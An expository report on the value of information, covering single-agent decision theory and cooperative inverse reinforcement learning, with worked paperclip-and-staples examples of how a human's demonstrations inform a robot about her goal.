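# The value of information when a human and a robot both act

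## What information is worth to a single decision-maker

The value of information is how much a decision-maker's best expected payoff rises when the choice can depend on a signal. Decision theorists developed the idea for a single agent learning from a source with no aims of its own, such as a blood test or a market survey. This report covers how the idea changes when the source is a human who knows the goal she and a robot have in common, and who can choose her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them.

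We begin with the single-agent theory because many of the problems in the two-agent case come from assumptions that a lone decision-maker rarely has to think about.

### The robot on its own

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that makes office supplies for someone whose taste it does not know. The goal parameter θ, a number between 0 and 1, represents that taste. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The robot acts once and can make 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips, written as (0, 90), (50, 50) and (90, 0), with paperclips first. In the paper, a human also acts, before the robot does. We leave her out for now, so θ is simply a fact that the robot does not know.

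The robot starts with a *prior*, its probability distribution over θ before observing anything. Here the prior is uniform, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Before choosing, the robot may observe a *signal*, which is anything whose probability depends on θ. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a *posterior*, its distribution over θ given the signal. The *expected payoff* of an option is its payoff averaged over the robot's current distribution.

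Because the payoff is linear in θ, the average payoff depends on the distribution only through its mean, m. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for their game, in which a robot that will learn nothing further does best by acting as if θ equalled the mean of its belief. On average, the staples batch is worth 90(1 − m) and the paperclips batch 90m, while the mixed batch is always worth 50. Staples are therefore best when m is below 4/9, paperclips when it is above 5/9, and the mixed batch in between. Under the prior, m is 1/2, so either specialised batch would be worth 45 on average, and the robot makes 50 of each item for a payoff of 50.

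Suppose instead that the robot learns θ exactly before it chooses.

| True θ | Best option | Average payoff in this range | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 4/9 | (0, 90) | 70 | 4/9 |
| 4/9 to 5/9 | (50, 50) | 50 | 1/9 |
| above 5/9 | (90, 0) | 70 | 4/9 |

The 70 is the midpoint between 90, which the robot earns at the extreme values of θ, and 50, which it earns at the thresholds. The overall average is (4/9 × 70) + (1/9 × 50) + (4/9 × 70) = 610/9, or about 67.78. Perfect information is therefore worth about 17.78 to this robot.

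For the general formula, write u(a, θ) for the payoff of option a. The value of a signal S with possible readings s is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(S)=\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a E\left[u(a,\theta)\mid s\right]-\max_a E\left[u(a,\theta)\right],$$

the expected maximum minus the maximum expectation. With perfect information the signal is θ itself, and the first term becomes the expectation of max u(a, θ).

Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000) gave an early textbook treatment of the value of a sample. In a 1966 article (reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984), Ronald Howard imagined buying the facts from a clairvoyant. No real experiment on a question can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer to it. Howard compared the clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine against which engineers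 measure real ones.

A study of θ, however thorough, is therefore worth at most 17.78 to this robot. A much cruder signal is worth almost as much. If the robot learns only whether θ is above or below 1/2, its posterior mean becomes 3/4 or 1/4, it earns 90 × 3/4 = 67.5, and the signal is worth 17.5.

(There is a second definition in use. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* separates the gain in expected utility, which is the formula above, from the most one should pay for the signal. The two can come apart when attitudes to risk matter. They agree here, where payoffs and costs simply add.)

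### Why a free signal cannot hurt a lone chooser

The best-known proof that the value is never negative is I. J. Good's, in a three-page note of 1967 that Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out step by step. Let a* be an option that is best under the prior. After any reading s the receiver can still pick a*, so

$$\max_a E\left[u(a,\theta)\mid s\right]\;\ge\;E\left[u(a^*,\theta)\mid s\right].$$

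Multiplying both sides by P(s) and summing over all readings turns the left side into the expected payoff with the signal. The right side becomes the expected payoff of a* under the prior, because the posteriors average to the prior. This is the best the receiver could do without seeing the signal. The two sides are equal only if a* stays optimal after every reading that can occur.

Ahmed and Salow offer an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that can set a separate tax regime in each American state can do at least as well as one that must set a single regime for the whole country, because it can choose the same one everywhere.

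Before Good, Frank Ramsey proved a version of the result in the 1920s, in a manuscript later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and Torsell shows that the logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Ramsey's argument is geometric, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, draws the same picture for a finite list of options. The best achievable expected payoff, plotted against the belief, is a convex curve. For the robot, it falls from 90 at m = 0 to 50 at m = 4/9, stays flat until m = 5/9, and rises back to 90 at m = 1. Observing a signal replaces one point on this curve with several possible points around it, with the same average m. Because the curve is convex, their average payoff can't be lower than the original payoff, and it stays the same if they all lie on the flat section.

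A signal can easily be worth nothing, because it can change the robot's belief without changing its action. Suppose a sensor reports which half θ lies in but errs with probability 2/5. After a report of "high", the robot's mean is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. This is below 5/9, so the robot still makes the mixed batch.

The proof depends on two premises. The first is that the probability of each reading, given θ, does not depend on what the receiver plans to do with it, and that looking changes neither θ nor her options. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this premise with an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment but lights it beforehand to check that it is dry, so it can no longer be used. The second premise is that the receiver can ignore the signal without anyone else reacting. If others did react, a* might no longer be available at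 its old payoff.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case in which a chooser does better to decline free information because someone else has reacted in advance to whether he will look. A reliable predictor has filled two boxes. If she predicted that he would look out of the window to see whether it is raining, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted that he would not look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. He gives each prediction a 50% chance. Without looking, he takes the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If he looks, he becomes confident that she predicted it and takes the black box, which has an expected payoff of only $0.50 by his earlier probabilities. This calculation uses causal decision theory, which counts what an act causes and ignores what it is merely evidence for.

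A blood test satisfies both premises, but a human being watched by the robot may satisfy neither, because she can choose what to show based on how she expects the robot to interpret it. When several players adjust to one another, extra information can even do harm.

Ahmed and Salow question a less obvious assumption, that the receiver always knows which reading she has received. They imagine an unmarked clock face with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells the viewer only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on an even number, and she loses. If the hand is at an even number, two of the three positions are odd, so she bets on odd and loses again. She can work this out beforehand, so she should prefer not to look. The example depends on a contested view of perception, because a viewer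 who knew exactly which three positions her glance had left open could infer that the hand was on the middle one. Signals with clearly distinct values, such as a record of which button someone pressed, need not raise the problem.

### When one signal is better than another

A signal's value depends on the decision it serves, but some pairs of signals rank the same way in every decision. Suppose one sensor reports exactly which half of its range θ lies in, and another gives the same report but errs with probability 1/5. The exact sensor is worth 17.5. When the noisy sensor reports "high", the mean of θ is 0.65 and the robot earns 58.5, so that signal is worth 8.5. The exact sensor is never worth less than the noisy one, whatever the decision, because its owner can reproduce the noisy signal by flipping the exact report with probability 1/5.

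That is the idea behind Blackwell's order. A signal S is *more informative* than a signal T if someone holding S could produce T by adding noise, that is, by a random step Q that depends on the reading of S and on nothing else:

$$P(t\mid\theta)=\sum_s Q(t\mid s)\,P(s\mid\theta).$$

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that S is then at least as valuable as T whatever the options and payoffs are. The holder of S can add the noise herself and act on the result as a holder of T would, so she can always do at least as well as he does. It is harder to prove the converse, that if S is at least as valuable as T in every decision problem, then T is S plus noise. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only where the unknown fact has two possible values. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with proving the equivalence for experiments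 with finitely many outcomes, and removes the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

Noise also affects beliefs. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, it can only pull posteriors toward the prior. In the sensor example, it lowered the posterior mean after a "high" report from 0.75 to 0.65.

Plenty of pairs have no order. Suppose one signal reveals which half θ lies in and another reveals which third. The thirds give posterior means of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, payoffs of 75, 50 and 75, and an average of 66.67. For this robot, knowing the half is slightly better. Upgrade the robot so that its mixed batch is (70, 70), and the ranking reverses:

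| Signal | Value with a (50, 50) batch | Value with a (70, 70) batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ exactly | 17.78 | 4.44 |
| which half | 17.50 | 0 |
| which third | 16.67 | 3.33 |
| which half, wrong 1 time in 5 | 8.50 | 0 |
| which half, wrong 2 times in 5 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that can make 70 of each item needs strong evidence before it specialises. A mean of 3/4 is too low (90 × 3/4 = 67.5), but a mean of 5/6 is high enough (90 × 5/6 = 75). Neither signal is a noisy copy of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem either one can be worth more, depending on the decision problem.

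### Paying for signals that only work together

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991), a paper on diagnostic software, defines the *net value of information* as the value of a test minus its cost. If a reading from the sensor that errs one time in five costs 5, its net value is 3.5, so the robot should buy it.

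Builders of diagnostic programs made this comparison one test at a time, assuming at each step that the decision-maker would act straight after the next result. Heckerman and colleagues call this assumption myopic and note that the procedure contradicts it whenever it recommends a second test. A myopic decision-maker can stop testing too early. If the robot can buy independent readings at 0.5 each from the sensor that errs two times in five, one reading is worth nothing, so its net value is −0.5 and a myopic robot buys none. But two readings agree with probability 0.52, and when they do, the mean moves past the threshold, to about 0.596 or 0.404, and the robot earns about 53.65. When they disagree, it earns 50. The average is 51.9, so the pair is worth 1.9, which is more than its cost of 1.

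With the better sensor, by contrast, the second reading adds less than the first. The first is worth 8.5 and the two together are worth 10.1, so the second adds only 1.6. Two signals are *substitutes* if each adds less once the other is known, and *complements* if each adds more. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an extreme case of complements, equivalent to estimating whether two fair coins landed differently. Measured by the reduction in expected squared error, seeing either coin alone is worth 0 and seeing both is worth 1/4.

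Howard's 1966 article gives a milder example from business. A firm bidding for a contract is unsure of its own cost and the lowest rival bid, which are independent. Learning its cost would add 1/96 to its expected profit. Learning the rival bid would add 27/96, because the firm could then control whether it wins. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the two values combined.

Whether two signals are complements depends on the decision as well as on the signals. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) illustrates this with the share prices of two companies. The prices may be complements for a trader deciding which of the two to invest in, but may be substitutes for someone facing a different decision.

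The number of possible test sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests, so checking them all soon becomes impossible. As a compromise, Heckerman and colleagues propose ranking the tests by net value when no single test is worth its cost, then checking whether the top two together are worth theirs, then the top three, and so on, with a normal approximation for large groups. It is unclear how much harm myopic analysis, which looks only one test ahead, does in practice. They cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. But *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) notes that several greedy methods for more general probabilistic models had no theoretical guarantees.

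### Information gathering as ordinary planning

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) makes it unnecessary to calculate the value of information separately. In *Partial Observability*, Sutton and Barto build it from an ordinary Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. They add a set of observations and a function O that gives the probability of each observation after each action in each state. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. O is fixed before planning starts, which is the first premise of Good's proof in another notation.

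Planning then runs over beliefs. If V(b) is the most the agent can expect from belief b onward,

$$V(b)=\max_a\left\{r(b,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b')\right\},$$

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and b′ is the belief after taking action a and observing o. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought these techniques over from operations research. Buying a reading is one more action on the list. Its immediate reward is minus its price, and any benefit comes through the second term, when the beliefs that follow have a higher value on average.

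The weak sensor shows how this works. The hidden state θ never changes, the robot can take at most two readings, and γ is 1. After one report of "high", stopping yields 50, while a second reading yields an average of 51.9, or 51.4 after subtracting 0.5 for the reading. A report of "low" gives the same values by symmetry. Taking the first reading therefore yields an average of 51.4 − 0.5 = 50.9, compared with 50 for making the mixed batch at once, so the robot takes the reading, which it would not do under the one-step rule.

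The drawback of POMDPs is the computation they require. The number of plans that respond to observations grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and exact planning is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. Many POMDPs with only a few states, actions and observations are intractable to solve exactly.

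## The game in which the human knows the goal and both players act

In a POMDP, a fixed function gives the probability of each observation, which suits a sensor. But if the robot is observing the actions of a person who wants it to succeed, the probabilities depend on how she chooses to act, and she may act differently once she knows that the robot is watching. An *assistance game* therefore makes her a second player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined this game under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's goal from their behaviour.

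### The pieces of the game

| Piece | Meaning | In the paperclip game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | the possible states of the world | how many of each item exist, and whose turn it is |
| AH and AR | the actions open to the human and to the robot | (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0) for her; (0, 90), (50, 50), (90, 0) for the robot |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | the new items join the old ones |
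| Θ | the possible values of the goal parameter θ | all numbers from 0 to 1 |
| u | the reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θp + (1 − θ)q for the p paperclips and q staples made on that turn |
| P0 | the prior over starting states and goals | nothing made yet, θ uniform |
| γ | the discount factor | 1, so later rewards count in full |

The game begins with a starting state and θ drawn from P0. Only the human sees θ, though both players know P0. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions simultaneously, and then see what the other did, so θ is the only private information. The paperclip game has two turns. Only the human's action counts on the first turn and only the robot's on the second, so the robot sees what she made before it makes anything.

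Other papers change the order of moves. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the human goes first at every step, and the robot sees her action before choosing its own. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), the robot goes first and the human sees its action before choosing hers, because people can usually predict a robot's next action once they see it begin.

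Both players earn the same reward, but the robot's choices can depend only on states and actions, not on the rewards so far. This restriction matters because when the human makes two staples, the reward is 2(1 − θ), and a robot that saw that number could calculate θ immediately.

The reward contains no bonus for teaching or learning, so the human's only reason to teach is that a better-informed robot will make more of what she wants. The definition also allows speech, since a sentence would be one more action in AH. In the paperclip game, though, she has only three actions, too few to convey every value of θ.

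### Policy pairs and equilibria

A policy for the human specifies what she does for every goal and every history of play. A policy for the robot specifies what it does for every history, without access to θ. Together they form a *policy pair* (πH, πR), whose value is the expected discounted sum of shared rewards:

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,u(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right].$$

A player's policy is a *best response* if it earns the most possible given the other player's policy. In an *equilibrium*, each policy is a best response to the other. An *optimal policy pair* has the highest J of all pairs.

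Every optimal pair is an equilibrium. Let (πH\*, πR\*) be optimal, and suppose the human switches to some other policy πH while the robot keeps πR\*. The result is still a policy pair, so

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R^*)\le J(\pi_H^*,\pi_R^*).$$

J is also each player's own payoff, so neither the human nor the robot gains by switching. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) calls this point obvious and credits it to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on teams. The argument depends on the shared reward, because if the players had separate payoffs, one of them might gain by a switch that lowered the total. *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* adds that the players never need to randomise to play optimally, because a randomised pair of strategies earns a weighted average of what deterministic pairs earn.

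In the paperclip game, the optimal robot makes the staples batch if the human makes two staples, the mixed batch if she makes one of each, and the paperclips batch if she makes two paperclips. These choices give totals of 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ respectively, and she picks the largest. She makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554. The average total is 69.27.

An equilibrium need not be optimal. Suppose the robot makes the mixed batch after two staples and the staples batch after one of each. The human's best response is then to make one of each when θ is below 39/88, two staples from there to 26/47, and two paperclips above that. The robot's interpretation of her choices looks odd but is correct given this behaviour, and neither player can do better by changing alone. Yet the pair earns only about 69.03 on average, because she makes a paperclip she hardly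 wants whenever she strongly prefers staples.

### The human as part of the environment

Two years before CIRL, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, had described a helper that must work out what someone is trying to do. Their *hidden-goal Markov decision process* has nearly the same pieces as an assistance game, with one addition. The human's policy π is itself part of the model. It gives the probability of each of her actions for each state and goal, and the robot uses it to update its belief about the goal g whenever she takes an action a in state s:

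$$P(g\mid O_t)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(g\mid O_{t-1})\,\pi(a\mid s,g),$$

where O_t is everything observed up to time t and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The human need not be an expert. Fern and colleagues start by assuming she is close to rational, then revise their estimate of her policy π as they observe more of her behavior. But the robot holds π fixed whenever it plans, so its problem is the kind of POMDP a lone robot faces. They state that their model treats her as unaware of the robot's presence and beliefs.

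For some tasks that is good enough. In one of their experiments, twelve graduate students fetched objects in a grid of rooms while an assistant tried to open the right doors ahead of them. Two versions of the assistant cut the number of actions the students had to take by 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25%. The students didn't need to signal anything, because the assistant could infer much about where they were going from an efficient route. Some students kept to a fixed route whatever the assistant did, as the model assumes, but others were more flexible.

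The model leaves out two dependencies that form a circle. The first is that the meaning of an action depends on the human's whole policy. If the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2, then the mean of the robot's belief becomes 1/4 when it sees two staples. If she does so only when θ is below 1/3, as in another policy that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider, the mean becomes 1/6. To interpret the action, the robot therefore has to know what she would have made if her goal had been different. Lazarski and Fisac single this out as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

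Her policy, in turn, depends on how the robot will respond. Suppose the robot assumes that she gives *expert demonstrations*, meaning that she does what is best for the task, ignoring what the robot learns from it. An expert makes one of each only at θ = 1/2, where she is indifferent. Now let θ be 0.48. If she makes two staples, as an expert would, the robot adds 90 more and the total is worth 47.84. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 1/2 and makes the mixed batch, for a total of 51. So she does better by departing from the policy the robot assumes. Once she does, making one of each no longer implies that θ = 1/2, so the robot's inference is no longer valid.

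Fisac and colleagues write the circle as equations. Their human is *Boltzmann-rational*, so she usually but not always picks the better action. If b is the robot's belief and b′ its belief after she acts, then

$$\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)},\qquad b'(\theta)\propto \pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\,b(\theta).$$

Here β measures how reliably she picks the better action, and Q is her expected total reward, including the reward from what the robot later does with belief b′. Because b′ and Q depend on each other, we have to solve for them together.

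An estimate of π made under one robot may be wrong under another, so a better estimate would not remove the difficulty. This can happen even when the human isn't trying to inform the robot. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a game in which the robot commits to a policy before each episode and the human takes that policy into account when planning. When the robot's job is to unlock doors in a maze, her path depends on which doors she expects it to unlock. From the same square and with the same goal, she may go left under one robot policy and right under another, and a single table π(a | s, g) cannot represent both.

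### Three meanings of "value of information"

For a lone robot, the value of a signal was the difference between two maxima, one with the signal and one without. With two players, the value also depends on whose choices vary in each maximum and on what the robot learns. This gives three quantities, which can differ even in the same game.

The game is easiest to write for a single round, in the form that *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses. The human's policy πH maps goals to actions, and the robot's policy πR maps her actions to its own. J(πH, a) is the value when the human follows πH and the robot takes action a whatever she does.

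The **gain from watching** is what the robot adds by responding to a human whose policy stays the same:

$$G_{\text{watch}}(\pi_H)=\max_{\pi_R}J(\pi_H,\pi_R)-\max_{a}J(\pi_H,a).$$

This is the single-agent value of information with a person as the sensor. Both premises of Good's proof still hold, because the probability of each of her actions, given θ, does not depend on the robot's plans, and the robot can ignore her without her reacting. The gain is therefore never negative. In longer games, too, finding the best response to a fixed human policy means solving a single-agent POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits this result to Shah and colleagues (2020).

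Blackwell's order holds only in part. If one human policy is more informative than another, the robot's own output is worth at least as much under the more informative policy. The total may still be lower, because the human's actions also earn rewards, and the more informative policy may earn less on her turn.

The **gain from visibility** is what the pair adds when the robot can see her actions and both players may change their plans:

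$$G_{\text{vis}}=\max_{\pi_H,\pi_R}J(\pi_H,\pi_R)-\max_{\pi_H,a}J(\pi_H,a).$$

Neither of Good's premises holds in its original form. The human now chooses the signal's probabilities, and she would choose differently if the robot ignored the signal. The gain still can't be negative, but for a slightly different reason. The pair can use the best plan they would have had if the robot couldn't see the signal, and the robot can ignore what it sees. But this requires the players to choose their plans jointly. If they only reach some equilibrium, letting the robot see the signal isn't guaranteed to help them.

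The gain from visibility is also at least as large as the gain from watching a human who follows the policy that is best when the robot can't see her, because she can still follow that policy when it can. Any difference between the two gains comes from the players re-planning.

The **gain from telling** is what remains if someone then gives the robot θ outright:

$$G_{\text{tell}}=E\left[\max_{a_H,a_R}u(a_H,a_R;\theta)\right]-\max_{\pi_H,\pi_R}J(\pi_H,\pi_R).$$

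The expectation is the *oracle value*, which, as Lazarski and Fisac note, no policy pair can exceed. A report from Howard's clairvoyant reveals θ whatever anyone plans, so it satisfies the premise that the human's signals violated. The pair can also ignore the report and act as before. The benefit now has a different source, because once the robot knows θ, the human no longer has to inform it and can go back to doing whatever is best for the task.

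The paperclip game gives numbers for all three. If the robot can't see her, the human makes her favourite pair of items, worth 1.5 on average, and the robot makes the mixed batch, for a total of 51.5. If both know θ, the total is 69.28. Between these lie three cases in which the robot sees her action and responds as well as it can:

| What the human does | Gain from watching her | Total | Shortfall from the oracle value |
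| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| makes one of each when θ is in the middle third | 16.67 | 68.11 | 1.17 |
| gives an expert demonstration | 17.50 | 69.00 | 0.28 |
| plays her part in the optimal pair | 17.78 | 69.27 | 0.006 |

The gain from visibility is 69.27 − 51.5 = 17.77. Watching an expert would bring 17.50 of this, and re-planning adds the other 0.27. The gain from telling is the 0.006 in the last row, and nearly all of that comes from the human's own two items. The clairvoyant's answer is worth 17.78 to a lone robot but almost nothing to the optimal pair, because the robot already learns nearly everything it can use from the human's three actions.

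Fern and colleagues measure *regret*, the extra reward an assistant would earn if it knew the goal and the human's policy stayed fixed. This is close to the gain from telling. In the experiment with the doors, an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78% of the actions, while the better of the two real assistants saved 55%.

They also prove a limit on regret for tasks in which the assistant suggests an action at each step, the human accepts any suggestion that suits her goal, and bad suggestions carry no penalty. The assistant suggests an action that suits the most probable group of remaining goals. Every rejection at least halves the total prior probability of the goals that remain, so a goal with prior probability p can lead to at most log₂(1/p) rejections. With 16 equally likely goals, knowing the goal in advance would prevent at most four rejections, however long the task lasted.

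### What the definition takes for granted

The formulas rely on four idealisations, one of which is the common prior. The human can predict how an action will change the robot's belief only if she knows what the robot believed beforehand. Fisac and colleagues relax this slightly by letting her estimate the belief from the robot's behaviour and treating her errors as noise in her choices.

The goal θ also stays fixed, so earlier evidence about it remains relevant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ change in every round, but the whole sequence is set before play begins and doesn't depend on what the players do.

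The assumption that the human knows her goal is a stronger one. Someone trying out a new kind of stapler may not yet know whether she likes it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a human who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards how much she values each one. Her early choices may reflect her ignorance more than her preferences.

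The optimal pair of policies is the best the players can do if they agree on both policies before the human sees θ. (If they could talk freely afterwards, she could simply tell the robot θ.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players this way is infeasible in practice. Without an agreement, the robot needs a belief about her goal, she needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about that, and so on. In the work of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the players start with no common language and have to build one through repeated play, each learning separately.

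## What the human pays and gains by acting informatively

In the paperclip game, an expert demonstration yields an average total of 69.00, and a human who plans around the robot's interpretation raises it to 69.27. The increase is the robot's gain minus the human's loss. We can find both amounts by starting with an expert human and letting each player in turn choose a best response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the payoffs and the points at which the human changes her choice. The averages below follow from those payoffs.

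### Solving the paperclip game

An expert makes two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. At exactly 1/2, every pair is worth 1, and she makes one of each. Her pair is worth 1.5 on average.

The robot knows this policy, so it can infer from her action which half of the range θ lies in. As we saw for the lone robot, it then does best to specialise. It makes staples if she made two staples and paperclips if she made two paperclips, for an expected payoff of 67.5. If she made one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 1/2 and makes the mixed batch, but this almost never happens. The average total is 1.5 + 67.5 = 69.

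Now hold the robot's policy fixed and let the human choose again. She can get the mixed batch whenever she wants it, simply by making one of each. Her three options therefore lead to totals of 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ, and she is indifferent between neighbouring options where

$$92(1-\theta)=51\;\Rightarrow\;\theta=\tfrac{41}{92}\approx 0.446,\qquad 92\,\theta=51\;\Rightarrow\;\theta=\tfrac{51}{92}\approx 0.554.$$

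Between these two points she makes one of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02. In return, the robot's batch is worth 50 instead of 45.9. As θ moves away from 1/2, she gives up more and the robot's batch gains less, until both amounts equal 10/92 (about 0.109) at the indifference points, which is the most she ever gives up.

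The robot's best policy doesn't change. After two staples, the mean of its belief is now 41/184, or about 0.22, so the staples batch is still the best choice. After one of each, the mean is still 1/2. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other. The pair is also optimal. The robot has 27 possible policies, since it can make any of three batches after each of the human's three actions. Even when the human responds as well as she can, none of the other 26 averages more than 69.03, the value of the suboptimal equilibrium in the previous section, in which the robot makes the mixed batch after two staples and the staples batch after one of each.

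The human makes one of each with probability 10/92, or about 11% of the time. When she does, she gives up 0.054 of her own output on average, and the robot's output rises by 2.55. Averaged over all values of θ, she loses about 0.006 and the robot gains about 0.278.

| Case | Human's two items | Robot's batch | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot can't see what she makes | 1.500 | 50.000 | 51.50 |
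| She gives an expert demonstration | 1.500 | 67.500 | 69.00 |
| She responds to the robot that expects an expert (the optimal pair) | 1.494 | 67.778 | 69.27 |
| Someone tells the robot θ | 1.500 | 67.778 | 69.28 |

The robot's batch is worth about 0.0001 less in the third row than in the fourth. When θ is between 4/9 and 41/92, the robot would do better with the mixed batch, but the gain is smaller than what the human would give up to ask for it.

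### Why an expert demonstration need not be a best response

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove a theorem about *apprenticeship games*. These are assistance games with a learning phase, in which the players take turns acting, followed by a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. Let πE be the expert's policy and br(π) the other player's best response to π. The theorem is that there are apprenticeship games in which

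$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi_E))\neq\pi_E.$$

Even if the robot responds perfectly to an expert, the human's best response to that robot may not be to act like an expert. Hadfield-Menell (2021) proves this with a counterexample in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, writing out both players' policies for the paperclip game.

The reason is that the two policies maximise different things. For a game with one turn each, let a be the human's action and πR(a) the robot's response. An expert picks the action aE with the highest u(a; θ), but the best response maximises u(a; θ) + u(πR(a); θ). She should abandon aE whenever some other action satisfies

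$$u(\pi_R(a);\theta)-u(\pi_R(a_E);\theta)\;>\;u(a_E;\theta)-u(a;\theta).$$

The left side is the robot's gain and the right side is her loss. She loses almost nothing when she is nearly indifferent between two actions, so even a small improvement in the robot's choice justifies taking the one she slightly disfavors.

A robot that assumes its user will behave as an expert gives a well-informed user a reason to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if this earns somewhat less reward.

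An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the result arises only because the human and the robot have different actions. In the paperclip game, it does. If both could make the robot's three batches, an expert would make the mixed batch whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, and the robot could do no better than copy her. If both could make only the human's three pairs, copying would again be best, because one of each is never worth more than the better of the other two pairs. But the same conflict can arise when both have identical actions if the robot later has to act in a different situation from the one it watched. For example, the human's route from the front door to the kitchen may reveal little about which rooms the robot should avoid on its way there from the garage.

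The human can sometimes inform the robot without choosing a worse action. In some games, the human has several equally good actions and can choose the most informative one. Lazarski and Fisac call this zero-cost pedagogy.

### Instructive demonstrations in longer tasks

In the paperclip game we can check every policy. A demonstration in a longer task may consist of dozens of steps, and there are soon too many possible paths to check. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore offer an approximation for tasks where the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as how close the robot is to certain places. The goal θ is the list of weights. If φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along a path τ, the path's total reward is φ(τ)ᵀθ.

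With rewards of this kind, two policies that produce the same expected feature totals earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. A robot that assumes it has watched an expert can therefore aim to reproduce the feature totals it saw. This makes the totals the part of the demonstration that matters for the robot's later behaviour, and the human can choose her path with them in mind:

$$\tau_H=\arg\max_\tau\;\phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

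Here φθ lists the feature totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with goal θ. The first term is the reward the human earns during the demonstration. The second is a penalty for showing feature totals that differ from φθ, and η sets the penalty's weight. If η is zero, she behaves as an expert.

Suppose a map has two good places, worth 1 and 0.8 per step, and the human has ten steps. Ignore travelling time. An expert spends all ten steps at the better place and earns 10. If the robot expects someone with her goal to spend six steps at the first place and four at the second, the expert's path is misleading, because it could equally come from someone who doesn't value the second place at all. With η = 0.05, the rule has her spend seven steps at the first place and three at the second, which earns her 9.4, or 0.6 less than the expert. If η is 0.0125 or less, she spends all ten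 steps at the first place.

The squared distance stands in for the robot's regret, which is what the robot loses by not knowing θ. Ideally the human would minimise the regret itself, but calculating it for every candidate path takes a lot of computation. The squared distance takes much less, but it penalises an error in the feature totals equally whether or not the error would change what the robot does.

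Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the instructive rule in simulation on a grid. The human steers the robot from the middle of the map for the first half of the time. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. The rewards are bumps centred on places that both players know, but only the human knows how good or bad each place is. The robot estimates θ by *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes that people are exponentially more likely to take paths with higher rewards. They drew 500 sets of reward weights, with either 3 or 10 features, and used the same weights to compare an expert with a human who followed the instructive rule.

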